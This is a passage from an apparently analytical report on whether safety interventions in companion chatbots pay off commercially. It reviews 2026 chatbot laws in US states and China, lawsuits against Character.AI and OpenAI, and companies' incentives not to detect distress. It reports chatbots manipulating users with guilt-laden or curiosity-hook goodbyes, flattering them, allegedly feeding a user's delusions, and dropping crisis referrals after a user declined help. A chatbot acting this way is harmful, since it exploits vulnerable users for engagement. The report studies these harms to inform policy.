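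Effects on engagement have also reversed over time on other platforms. YouTube made its system recommend fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users. They were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years.

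Return visits respond especially slowly. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that when a social network changes how it ranks content, it can take about a month for half of the long-term effect on daily users to appear. If the effect builds up smoothly, the fraction visible after *t* days is

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 30)

or 15% after one week and 28% after two. Suppose a safety feature immediately reduces use by 1%, but also makes people trust the product more, which eventually increases use by 2%. With these invented numbers, a company would see the following.

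| Length of test | Measured change in use |
|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.70% |
| 2 weeks | −0.45% |
| 30 days | 0% |
| 90 days | +0.75% |
| 1 year | +1.00% |

A company that ended its test after two weeks would reject a feature that eventually increases use. A two-week test would also underestimate how many people an intervention drives away if they leave slowly.

Subscriptions make short tests even less reliable. Fewer than half of monthly subscribers reach a renewal date during a two-week test, so most have no occasion to cancel. Short tests also overrepresent heavy users, because someone who opens an app once a month may never enter the test. A time limit reduces heavy users' minutes the most, so an early result can exaggerate the average reduction.

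Companies also tend to end experiments early when the results look very bad, so a safety feature that sharply reduces use in its first week will rarely be tested for a year to see whether use recovers. A test that compares users with and without the feature also misses any benefit to the company as a whole, such as a regulator's trust, because that benefit is the same for both groups.

A company can't assume that an early loss from a safety intervention will turn into a gain. Most workshop participants thought that such reversals were rare and that published examples exaggerate how common they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months may be too short to rule out a later reversal, however, since Facebook's quality experiment took far longer to change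 direction.

Early losses are more likely to reverse when a company changes the quality or relevance of what it shows people. This suggests which chatbot guardrails might benefit the company in the long run. Making a chatbot less flattering is similar to demoting tabloid videos, since both reduce something people enjoy in the moment and may later resent. A forced break doesn't improve what the user reads, so there is less reason to expect its early losses to reverse.

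### Juries and lawmakers turn to design

In 2026 the cost of leaving a design unchanged began to rise. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta the day before. The Los Angeles award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

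In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed. It disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

A single $6 million award is too small to change a large platform's calculations. In the earlier example, a 1% loss cost $200 million a year, enough to pay for 33 such awards. But Allcott and colleagues count thousands of lawsuits over addictive design, and 1,000 awards of that size would total $6 billion. The incentive therefore depends on how many plaintiffs can win and whether the first verdict is upheld on appeal.

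In 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. TikTok can contest the finding before any final decision. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. By comparison, Instagram lost 1% of its revenue in its test of hidden like counts.

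California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, bans social media companies from offering addictive features to users under 16. TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026) reports that these include autoplay and algorithmic feeds based on a user's history and profile. A platform can drop these features for younger users or keep those users out. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) emphasises the second option in its headline. The wider package of laws allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against large platforms that negligently cause harm.

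Removing personalised feeds will probably reduce use much more than any prompt has. In experiments from 2020 described by Cunningham and colleagues, showing people posts in roughly chronological order reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The tests didn't focus on children, but they give some idea of how much user time the companies could lose. A law at least imposes the same rule on competitors, whereas in the model of addictive platforms discussed earlier, a company that holds back alone loses some of its users' time to rivals.

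Meta objects that it also uses personalisation to give teenagers relevant, age-appropriate content. The 2020 experiments partly support this argument, because chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. However, a platform could filter out harmful posts without using a teenager's history to hold their attention, so Meta's objection is a stronger argument against a badly designed replacement than against the law's aim.

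The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, has long opposed laws that restrict young people's access to social media or require platforms to check ages. It argues that these laws limit lawful speech and threaten everyone's privacy, since a platform can't identify children without also checking adults. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned against celebrating the verdicts, though it called Meta "a terrible company". Design is hard to separate from speech. Infinite scroll wouldn't hook anyone if every post were dull, so a court that punishes a platform for infinite scroll may in effect be punishing it for what people posted.

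These objections matter most for rules that exclude people. A rule that turns off autoplay for everyone needs no age check and removes no posts, though it also affects adults who like the feature.

### How a chatbot conversation differs

People stay on social media partly because other people are there. Someone who leaves Instagram may miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen, and Allcott and colleagues note that people may stay for this reason even if they would prefer the platform not to exist. Dana talks to the chatbot alone, so she could stop at midnight without missing anything her friends do. An individual limit should therefore be easier to keep on a chatbot than on social media.

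But her friends also can't see that she is in trouble. If she posted at 01:50 that she saw no point in waking up, someone who knew her might read it and call. In a private conversation, only the company's systems can notice. Weak interventions are therefore more worrying in chatbots than on social media, and harder for outsiders to discover. A researcher can open TikTok and see what it shows to a new account, but can't see what a chatbot writes to someone after months of private conversation.

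The social media experiments also provide little evidence about interventions triggered by a user's emotional state. TikTok's prompt and Allcott's limits were both based on time, and Project Daisy changed the app for everyone in the test, whatever their mood. A teenager who ignores a prompt between two videos is making a small choice about entertainment, but someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take the same prompt as a reply to what they said.

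The question at the end of a chatbot's reply is a rough equivalent of autoplay. A company could remove unnecessary closing questions for a random group of users, much as YouTube demoted tabloid videos, and follow the group for a year. It would have to count subscription renewals as well as messages, and ask users whether they were glad they stopped when they did. Small companion apps have too few users for such a test, but they could learn from a larger company's results if it published them.

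## What do the new chatbot laws require during a conversation?

Lawmakers have begun regulating chatbots without waiting for year-long experiments. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and China's national rules followed in July 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with such laws by September 2026. During a conversation, these laws mostly require a notice or a helpline number, which loses a company very little revenue. California has gone further for children, with time limits that only a parent can lift, but adults like Dana get much less protection.

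### Rules that run on a clock

In New York, companies must tell every user of a companion chatbot that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The statute, the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), doesn't require the notice to suggest a break. But the governor's press release, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the rule under "Interrupt extended use". A reminder is unlikely to make someone stop if she has known for months that her companion is a program.

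California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, but only for users the company knows to be minors (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). According to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law requires the same reminder for anyone the company has reason to believe is a minor. Washington's requires notices every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, but the notices only have to disclose that the chatbot isn't human.

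China requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. (The law firm summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but the full text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies it to everyone.)

The table applies these rules to a conversation that starts at 23:10 and continues without a pause.

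| Law | Whom the rule covers | First action after the start | What the user meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Children | 00:10 | The session ends |
| Washington (from January 2027) | Minors | 00:10 | Notice that the chatbot isn't human |
| China | Everyone | 01:10 | Reminder about the time |
| Washington (from January 2027) | Adults | 02:10 | Notice that the chatbot isn't human |
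| New York | Everyone | 02:10 | Notice that the chatbot isn't human |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | 02:10 | Break reminder |
| Oregon (from January 2027) | Known or suspected minors | 02:10 | Break reminder |

The three-hour notices would come twenty minutes after Dana writes that she sees no point in waking up. Companies could also easily avoid sending them. Gluck points out that SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it's unclear how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. If a company restarted it after five minutes without a message, many heavy users would never see a reminder.

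California's second chatbot law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", replaces reminders with time limits. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, the same day as the state's ban on addictive social media features for under-16s. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets default limits for users under 18 of one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, so they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's.

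Ending a session is the strongest intervention in any of these laws, but SB 1119 doesn't define a session or a day. If the company treats a one-minute pause as the end of a session, a 16-year-old who keeps Dana's hours can start another at 00:11. If it also counts use by calendar day, the daily limit doesn't stop her, because she uses 50 minutes before midnight and less than 110 minutes of the next day's allowance by 01:50. A company that counted use over the previous 24 hours would stop her soon after 01:10.

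The daily limit looks more promising than the session limit, since players in the Norwegian gambling trial usually resumed within minutes of a forced break. But each daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager could spend six hours a day across three companies' apps. SB 1119 also requires companies to actively promote parental controls. That should help parents find the controls, but it also gives companies regular opportunities to tell parents how to raise the limits.

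California will apparently not require break reminders for children during the first six months of 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties start on 1 July. The act deletes SB 243's rules for minors, and nothing in the text delays that deletion. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout. Most large companies will probably keep the reminders anyway, because Oregon's requirement begins on the day California's ends.

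### Rules triggered by what users write

All twelve state laws require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Tobey and colleagues note that companies usually must do this to offer the chatbot in the state. Some laws also cover eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others. This duty is the main protection that American law gives adults during a conversation. It covers users of any age in California, Oregon and Washington. It also does so in New York, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*.

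The company chooses the detector and its threshold. California and Oregon require "evidence-based" methods, while Washington requires "reasonable" ones. None of the three sets a maximum share of suicidal users that a detector may miss. Dana's message at 01:50 doesn't mention suicide, and Kim's experimental system missed a very similar sentence at every layer. A company whose detector missed her message could still argue that it had followed the law.

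California and Oregon require annual reports on the number of crisis referrals, and Washington requires companies to publish the number. The count is a poor measure of how well a detector works. In the earlier example, a detector that caught 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning raised 11,335 alarms per million users. One that caught 50% would raise 10,735, or 5% fewer, because most of the alarms are false in both cases.

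Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the company must also use clinical best practices to establish how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the helpline number. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to escalate when the signs are repeated or severe.

Oregon's law doesn't define "additional intervention", as Gluck observes. The term could mean asking about immediate danger, bringing in a human reviewer or showing the same hotline number again. Companies could exploit the lack of a definition, but little evidence would have supported a more precise rule, and an automatic lockout might have cut people off from the only conversation they were willing to have.

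A company could also argue that the duty lapses when a user refuses help and changes the subject, as the simulated user did in Nepal and colleagues' test. Someone who says "No thanks" to a helpline hasn't clearly continued to express suicidal thoughts. Yet some chatbots stopped urging outside help at this point.

Oregon's law covers only chatbots that are designed to simulate a relationship and that remember users, sustain personal conversations and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. A company could also avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. That would take away something that keeps people talking, but the chatbot would stop asking, unprompted, whether the user is safe. California's definition is harder to avoid because it depends on what a chatbot can do. Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots.

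When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 also requires it to either notify a linked parent, provided this doesn't put the child at risk, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required companies to notify linked parents by default within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk.

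The final law lets a company choose the crisis line every time. This protects children whose parents cause their distress. But a child who won't call a stranger may get no human help, and the company avoids sending an awkward message to the person who controls the account.

### China's rules on emotion and dependence

China's rules go furthest in addressing emotion directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are excluded if they don't provide such interaction.

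When a company finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, its chatbot must promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. City-Yuwa translates the term as extreme rises and falls in mood, so the rule may also cover someone like OpenAI's sleepless user who felt invincible. If there are clear signs of a threat to life, such as suicide or self-harm, or if the user is suffering a major financial loss, the company must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

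At 01:15, this rule would require the chatbot to respond to Dana more gently, but it wouldn't require a break. A calming reply keeps the conversation going and might lengthen it, so this emotional-state trigger hardly conflicts with revenue. At 01:50, the company might have to contact someone. Companies must ask users for details such as an emergency contact when they register. If Dana had named the boyfriend who has since left her, the message would go to him.

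The December 2025 draft also required providers to escalate suicide cases to human operators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final text omits this requirement. Cost may be one reason, since reviewing alarms at ChatGPT's scale would take about 19,000 people by the earlier estimate.

The measures require a weaker intervention for dependence. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that an AI service generates the replies. The measures also forbid companies from making dependence a goal of the service, or from flattering and indulging users in ways that cause it. These bans could matter more than the pop-up because they apply to the chatbot's design, but a regulator would have to distinguish prohibited flattery and indulgence from ordinary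 friendliness.

Companies have a lot of discretion here. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese social science journal, criticises the measures for unclear concepts and for classifying vulnerable people by a single standard. It proposes adding mental state as a criterion. The measures currently give special protection to minors and elderly people, but a 30-year-old with psychosis has the same status as any other adult.

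Most of these duties begin only when a company detects distress, so a company might try to avoid them by not looking for it. The measures limit this by requiring companies to identify risks promptly. Larger services, and new ones before launch, must also send regulators an assessment of how they recognise users in extreme states. But Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

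The most visible result so far is that companies have withdrawn products. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both shut down user-made personas around the July deadline, with about ten days' notice, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. Some users had modelled a persona on a dead relative and mourned its loss, much as Replika's customers mourned theirs. Personas were probably not valuable enough to a general assistant to justify the legal risk.

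ByteDance directed users of its Doubao app to Maoxiang, its companion app. Smaller apps also kept running. The people most attached to their companions may therefore have moved to products built around attachment. According to the Maoxiang privacy policy that Just Security examined, the company "may" require age verification, and users can trigger the mode for minors simply by stating that they are underage.

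Fines under the Chinese measures are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. California could seek the same amount for intentional violations affecting two children. But Chinese regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores can remove it, which would cost a popular app far more than the fine.

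### Goodbyes, purchases and advertisements

Several laws now restrict the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Oregon's law will require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a minor wants to end the conversation. That covers pleas to stay but probably not the curiosity hook, which doesn't rely on guilt and kept people talking more than twice as long in the experiment.

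California and Washington also restrict statements that discourage minors from taking breaks. Lawyers could argue about whether "one more thing before you go" qualifies. China's rule is clearer and protects adults too. Once a user asks to leave, even by typing a keyword, the company must promptly stop the service and may not use further conversation to keep them there. If "good night" counts as asking to leave, all five manipulative replies in the experiment would break this rule.

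SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from asking children for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship. Washington has a similar ban. Both restrict the wording of a request, not its timing. A companion could not tell a 15-year-old that the relationship will end without a payment, but an app could still show a neutral upgrade screen in the middle of an argument, as BIMOBIMO's message limit can. If the FTC complaint is right that Replika's sales messages appear at emotionally charged moments, changing their wording might be enough to comply.

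SB 1119 bars companies from targeting a child with advertising based on personal information from the conversation. They may still show ads based on age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. A company could therefore show a lonely teenager an ad for shoes, as long as it didn't use her loneliness to select the ad. Within the two-hour limit, companies can still earn more advertising revenue when a child stays longer. At Talkie's estimated rate, an hour lost to that limit would cost less than half a cent.

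From July 2027, companies must also switch off push notifications and long-term memory for children by default. These defaults may reduce repeat visits more than any message about breaks. But the notification rule doesn't mention email, which Seewa AI uses to win back inactive users. A message suggesting that a child needs to return frequently could still violate SB 1119 if the chatbot writes it.

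### Audits and the right to sue

SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits. The first is due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Further audits are due every two years and before any major change that raises the risk to children. The company picks and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must describe how the company tested whether its protective measures work, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

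Such tests could provide the missing evidence on how much harm interventions prevent, but the public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general gets a longer summary and can obtain the full report for cause. The version of the bill before the Assembly committee in July 2026 would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law dropped that provision.

The audits also won't cover most companion apps, because companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's annualized revenue was about $64 million in August 2026. Large general-purpose chatbots will therefore be audited, while the companies with the strongest commercial reasons to encourage attachment may not be for years.

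A child who suffers actual harm because a company broke SB 1119's main safety rules can sue for damages and legal fees. For emotional harm, the child must show serious distress. Under SB 243, a person with a recognised injury can claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving a loss that large. Once California moves its rules for minors out of SB 243, families will lose that minimum for a missed break reminder. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

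OpenAI supported SB 1119. According to the committee's analysis, the bill builds on the framework of a chatbot ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media introduced earlier in 2026. Other child safety advocates criticised the measure's content and the attempt to go around the legislature, and the sponsors halted it.

OpenAI may have supported the law because it thought the rules were right. It also had little to lose, since ChatGPT's advertising brought in only about $1 per user per year in August and the limits apply to its rivals too. The alternative could have been tougher. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's position wasn't simply the industry's. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 in its July form unless lawmakers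 reduced requirements it considered burdensome.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York has taken a different approach with *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act bars companies from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, unsolicited questions about the user's feelings, and any suggestion of a personal relationship. It does not set a time limit or require break reminders.

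One item on the list directly concerns the conflict between safety and revenue. It covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A company could break this provision by training a chatbot to keep a distressed teenager talking when its own rules called for a referral. But because the standard is the company's own guardrails, the provision could penalise a company that wrote strict rules and sometimes failed to follow them more than one that wrote hardly any.

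Another item restricts the use of information about a user's health or personal life from more than twelve hours ago or from any earlier session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to create the sense of a lasting relationship. It could also block a useful safeguard, OpenAI's safety notes, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. New York's text makes no exception for these notes, but California's definition of long-term memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so the same note about a suicidal 16-year-old could be lawful in California and unlawful in New York.

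*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a simpler example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, the law may stop the chatbot from using the allergy information to warn the child.

The act applies to features that produce these outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad reply might violate it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and recover profits. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck said that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. A cautious company might make its chatbot colder with every teenager, including those who need to be asked how they feel.

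### Age checks, privacy and access to help

To apply rules for children, a company has to know which users are children. New York's act protects only users whom the company actually knows to be minors, but it also requires an age check before anyone gets the restricted features. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State called these standards conflicting and objected that an earlier version in effect made every user prove their age. An adult who wants to discuss a breakup with a warm chatbot may well not want to show identification first.

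Both states have tried to limit the harm to privacy. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the data immediately after the check unless the law requires them to keep it. In California, a phone's operating system or app store can pass on only an age bracket. Eichen and Leong point out that websites will often need another method. They also note that proposed state regulations for social media, which will also set the standard for chatbots, reject a user's own statement of age as proof.

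A Californian company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections, or it can exclude children. If it excludes them, most of SB 1119's duties no longer apply, and it must only check ages and publish how it does so. Exclusion will probably be the cheapest choice for a small companion app. Teenagers who lie about their age would then get a product meant for adults, though supporters of strict rules may welcome exclusion.

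CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that New York should protect only children under 13, because a 16-year-old uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old. That difference is real, but the proposal would exclude teenagers the age of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14. California's law slightly relaxes its memory rules for users 16 and older.

The objection about access to help is harder to answer. Just Security cites research in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it helpful. That doesn't prove the advice made them safer, but it suggests that restrictions will take away something many value. The loss could be greatest for a child with no trusted adult, whose default limits in California can't change without a linked parent's account. SB 1119 requires timely support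 in a crisis but doesn't explain what should happen if the crisis begins just before the one-hour limit. A company could reasonably end the open-ended conversation but keep showing a screen that connects directly to a crisis line.

The Business Council also warned that poorer students would lose AI tutoring if companies withdrew it. New York's final text exempts some tools for research and technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A homework tool that relies on this exemption may therefore be unable to respond if a student writes that she wants to die.

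Brinsa reports that the trade group Tech:NYC says S9051B's vague language raises free speech concerns. Rules about what a chatbot may express are more open to this objection than a time limit or a duty to let users leave. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, says lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. That is a strong reason to require a crisis protocol, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should discard warning signs from earlier conversations.

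### What the laws leave out for adults

Dana is an adult, so most of the American rules don't protect her. The next table compares what the laws require for her, for an adult in China and for a 16-year-old in California, assuming the company correctly recognises each sign and the teenager starts a new session after each limit.

| Time | Adult in California or New York | Adult in China | 16-year-old in California from July 2027 |
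|---|---|---|---|
| 00:40 | Nothing | Nothing, unless she shows signs of dependence | First session has ended at 00:10 |
| 01:15 | Nothing | Calming replies and encouragement to seek help | Second session has ended at about 01:10 |
| 01:50 | Crisis referral | Help, and a message to her emergency contact if her life is clearly at risk | Crisis referral, plus a direct line or a message to a parent if the threat is imminent |

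According to a comparison by LegiPlex, an early draft of California's SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving any user rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. In July 2025, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described notices every three hours for all users. The final law dropped the rule on rewards and limited the repeated notices to users known to be minors.

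Federal law hasn't filled the gap. The FTC ordered companies to explain how they test and monetise companion chatbots, but nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

辛 (2026) compares American law with China's draft rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and traces the difference to two views of the user. American law lets adults decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's rules treat the relationship itself as a source of vulnerability. The American view has some merit because many adults value their companions and a regulator can't easily tell comfort from dependence. The sudden closures in China show how much a broad rule can take away from people who weren't harming themselves.

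But respecting adults' choices is also a reason to let them leave. A rule like China's on goodbyes would not require companies to check users' ages or estimate their moods, and it would apply only to people who had already decided to go. Manipulative goodbyes add so little usage that a company would lose almost nothing by dropping them.

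## Can lawsuits, taxes and markets make intervention pay?

The new laws give an adult like Dana little protection before 01:50, but if she were harmed, her family could sue. Under the decision rule, a company interested only in profit interrupts a user when p × e × s × H is greater than m. Lawsuits and fines raise the harm share, *s*, while taxes and different prices lower the lost margin, *m*. A legal duty to put users first would replace the rule. Lawsuits have the best record of getting chatbot companies to change, but they work badly against small apps with no assets to lose.

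### What the lawsuits have decided

In the earlier example, the company's threshold for interrupting matches society's when the company pays 34% of the $1 million that a case of serious harm costs. If it lost $6 million, the size of the Los Angeles award against Meta and Google, in one serious case out of 18, it would pay about a third of the harm. (The $1 million is an invented average over many kinds of harm. American agencies value a single life at more than $10 million, so for deaths alone the company would have to lose more than half the cases.)

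Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, Garcia v. Character Technologies, was the first major test. She argued for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm caused by its defective product even if the company was careful, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That argument works only if a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates her ruling. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

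Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, points out that Google and Character.AI's two founders also had to stay in the case. The court found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave the start-up significant help and knew about the dangers. Google can pay a large award that a start-up may not be able to, so the ruling gave Google a reason to care about guardrails.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' cases, including Garcia's. The court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), so other companies can't tell what a similar case would cost them.

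Raine v. OpenAI is now part of a larger proceeding. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, which lets one judge manage them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of them. Five concern deaths, and only two involve minors. Most chatbot statutes focus on children, so these suits may do more than the statutes to make companies protect adults.

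Four of the eight cases rely on negligence per se, the theory that breaking a safety law is proof of carelessness. Such claims should become easier to bring as more states require crisis protocols.

No case of this kind appears to have reached a jury. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the ruling addressed whether a parallel case in state court should block the federal one, not whether ChatGPT was defective.

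Lawsuits can burden companies long before a verdict, though. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, observes that courts now ask whether particular features work like the parts of an ordinary product. Even a company that wins may first have to hand over internal tests and records of design decisions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that one law firm has about 50 active clients with claims about ChatGPT. Fifty awards of $6 million would total $300 million, nearly a third of a year's ChatGPT advertising at the August rate.

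The evidence that lawsuits caused safety changes is mostly timing. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for teenagers five months after Conway's ruling and less than three months before the settlement. Lawmakers and regulators were also pressing the company over the same period, so it is unclear how much the ruling contributed.

Lawsuits may also lead to changes that have nothing to do with peak engagement. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes its case on behalf of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The complaint alleges that over three months of philosophical conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. If a jury accepted that account, OpenAI's safest response might be to exclude children or change how ChatGPT discusses death, because a better detector of distress would do little about a calm conversation.

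### A reason not to look

Liability often depends on what a company knew, and a company that screens conversations for danger knows more than one that doesn't. OpenAI's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. The company banned it but didn't refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

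A ban is about the strongest intervention a chatbot company has, and Van Rootselaar got around it by opening a second account. Victims and their families have filed dozens of lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence for not reporting her chats. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases instead of U.S. courts. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

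Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a different defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company can hardly say it could not have known once its own staff have flagged an account. These cases concern violence against others, but the same problem arises when a classifier flags a suicidal user.

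All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company pays for 1% of the harm when it had no warning and 10% when its own system had flagged the user. The earlier detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people per million who show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of those 1,500 comes to serious harm, or 1.5 cases per million people, and that intervening prevents a tenth of the harm among the people flagged.

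| Company's policy | Share paid without a warning | Share paid after a warning | Expected damages per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 1% | – | $15,000 |
| Looks and intervenes | 1% | 10% | $123,000 |
| Doesn't look | 10% | – | $150,000 |
| Looks and intervenes | 10% | 10% | $136,500 |

In the first pair of rows, the detector prevents $135,000 worth of harm but raises the company's damages by $108,000. A detector reduces damages only if the share of harm the company pays for after a warning, multiplied by the fraction of harm that still happens, is less than the share it pays for without a warning. If intervening prevents only 10% of the harm and the company would pay for 1% without a warning, its damages fall only if the share after a warning stays below about 1.1%.

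The second pair of rows removes the penalty for knowing. The detector saves the company $13,500 in damages, and interrupting all 11,335 flagged users costs it about $5,900, so using the detector is profitable. Courts could move towards this result by holding a company responsible for what a competent detector would have caught. Strict liability would also help, since ignorance is much less of a defence when the claim is that the product was defective.

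The state laws that require crisis detection also make it risky for companies not to look for users in crisis. But a company that worries about knowing too much could choose a detector that misses many of those users.

### Regulators and a company that can't pay

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika in 2025, a quarter of the maximum it had threatened and equal to the price of about 75,000 annual subscriptions. The fine was for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check ages, not for how the chatbot treated people in distress. Replika had already stopped its erotic roleplay two years earlier because of the authority's order and threat of a fine, so the fine itself mostly makes the next threat more believable.

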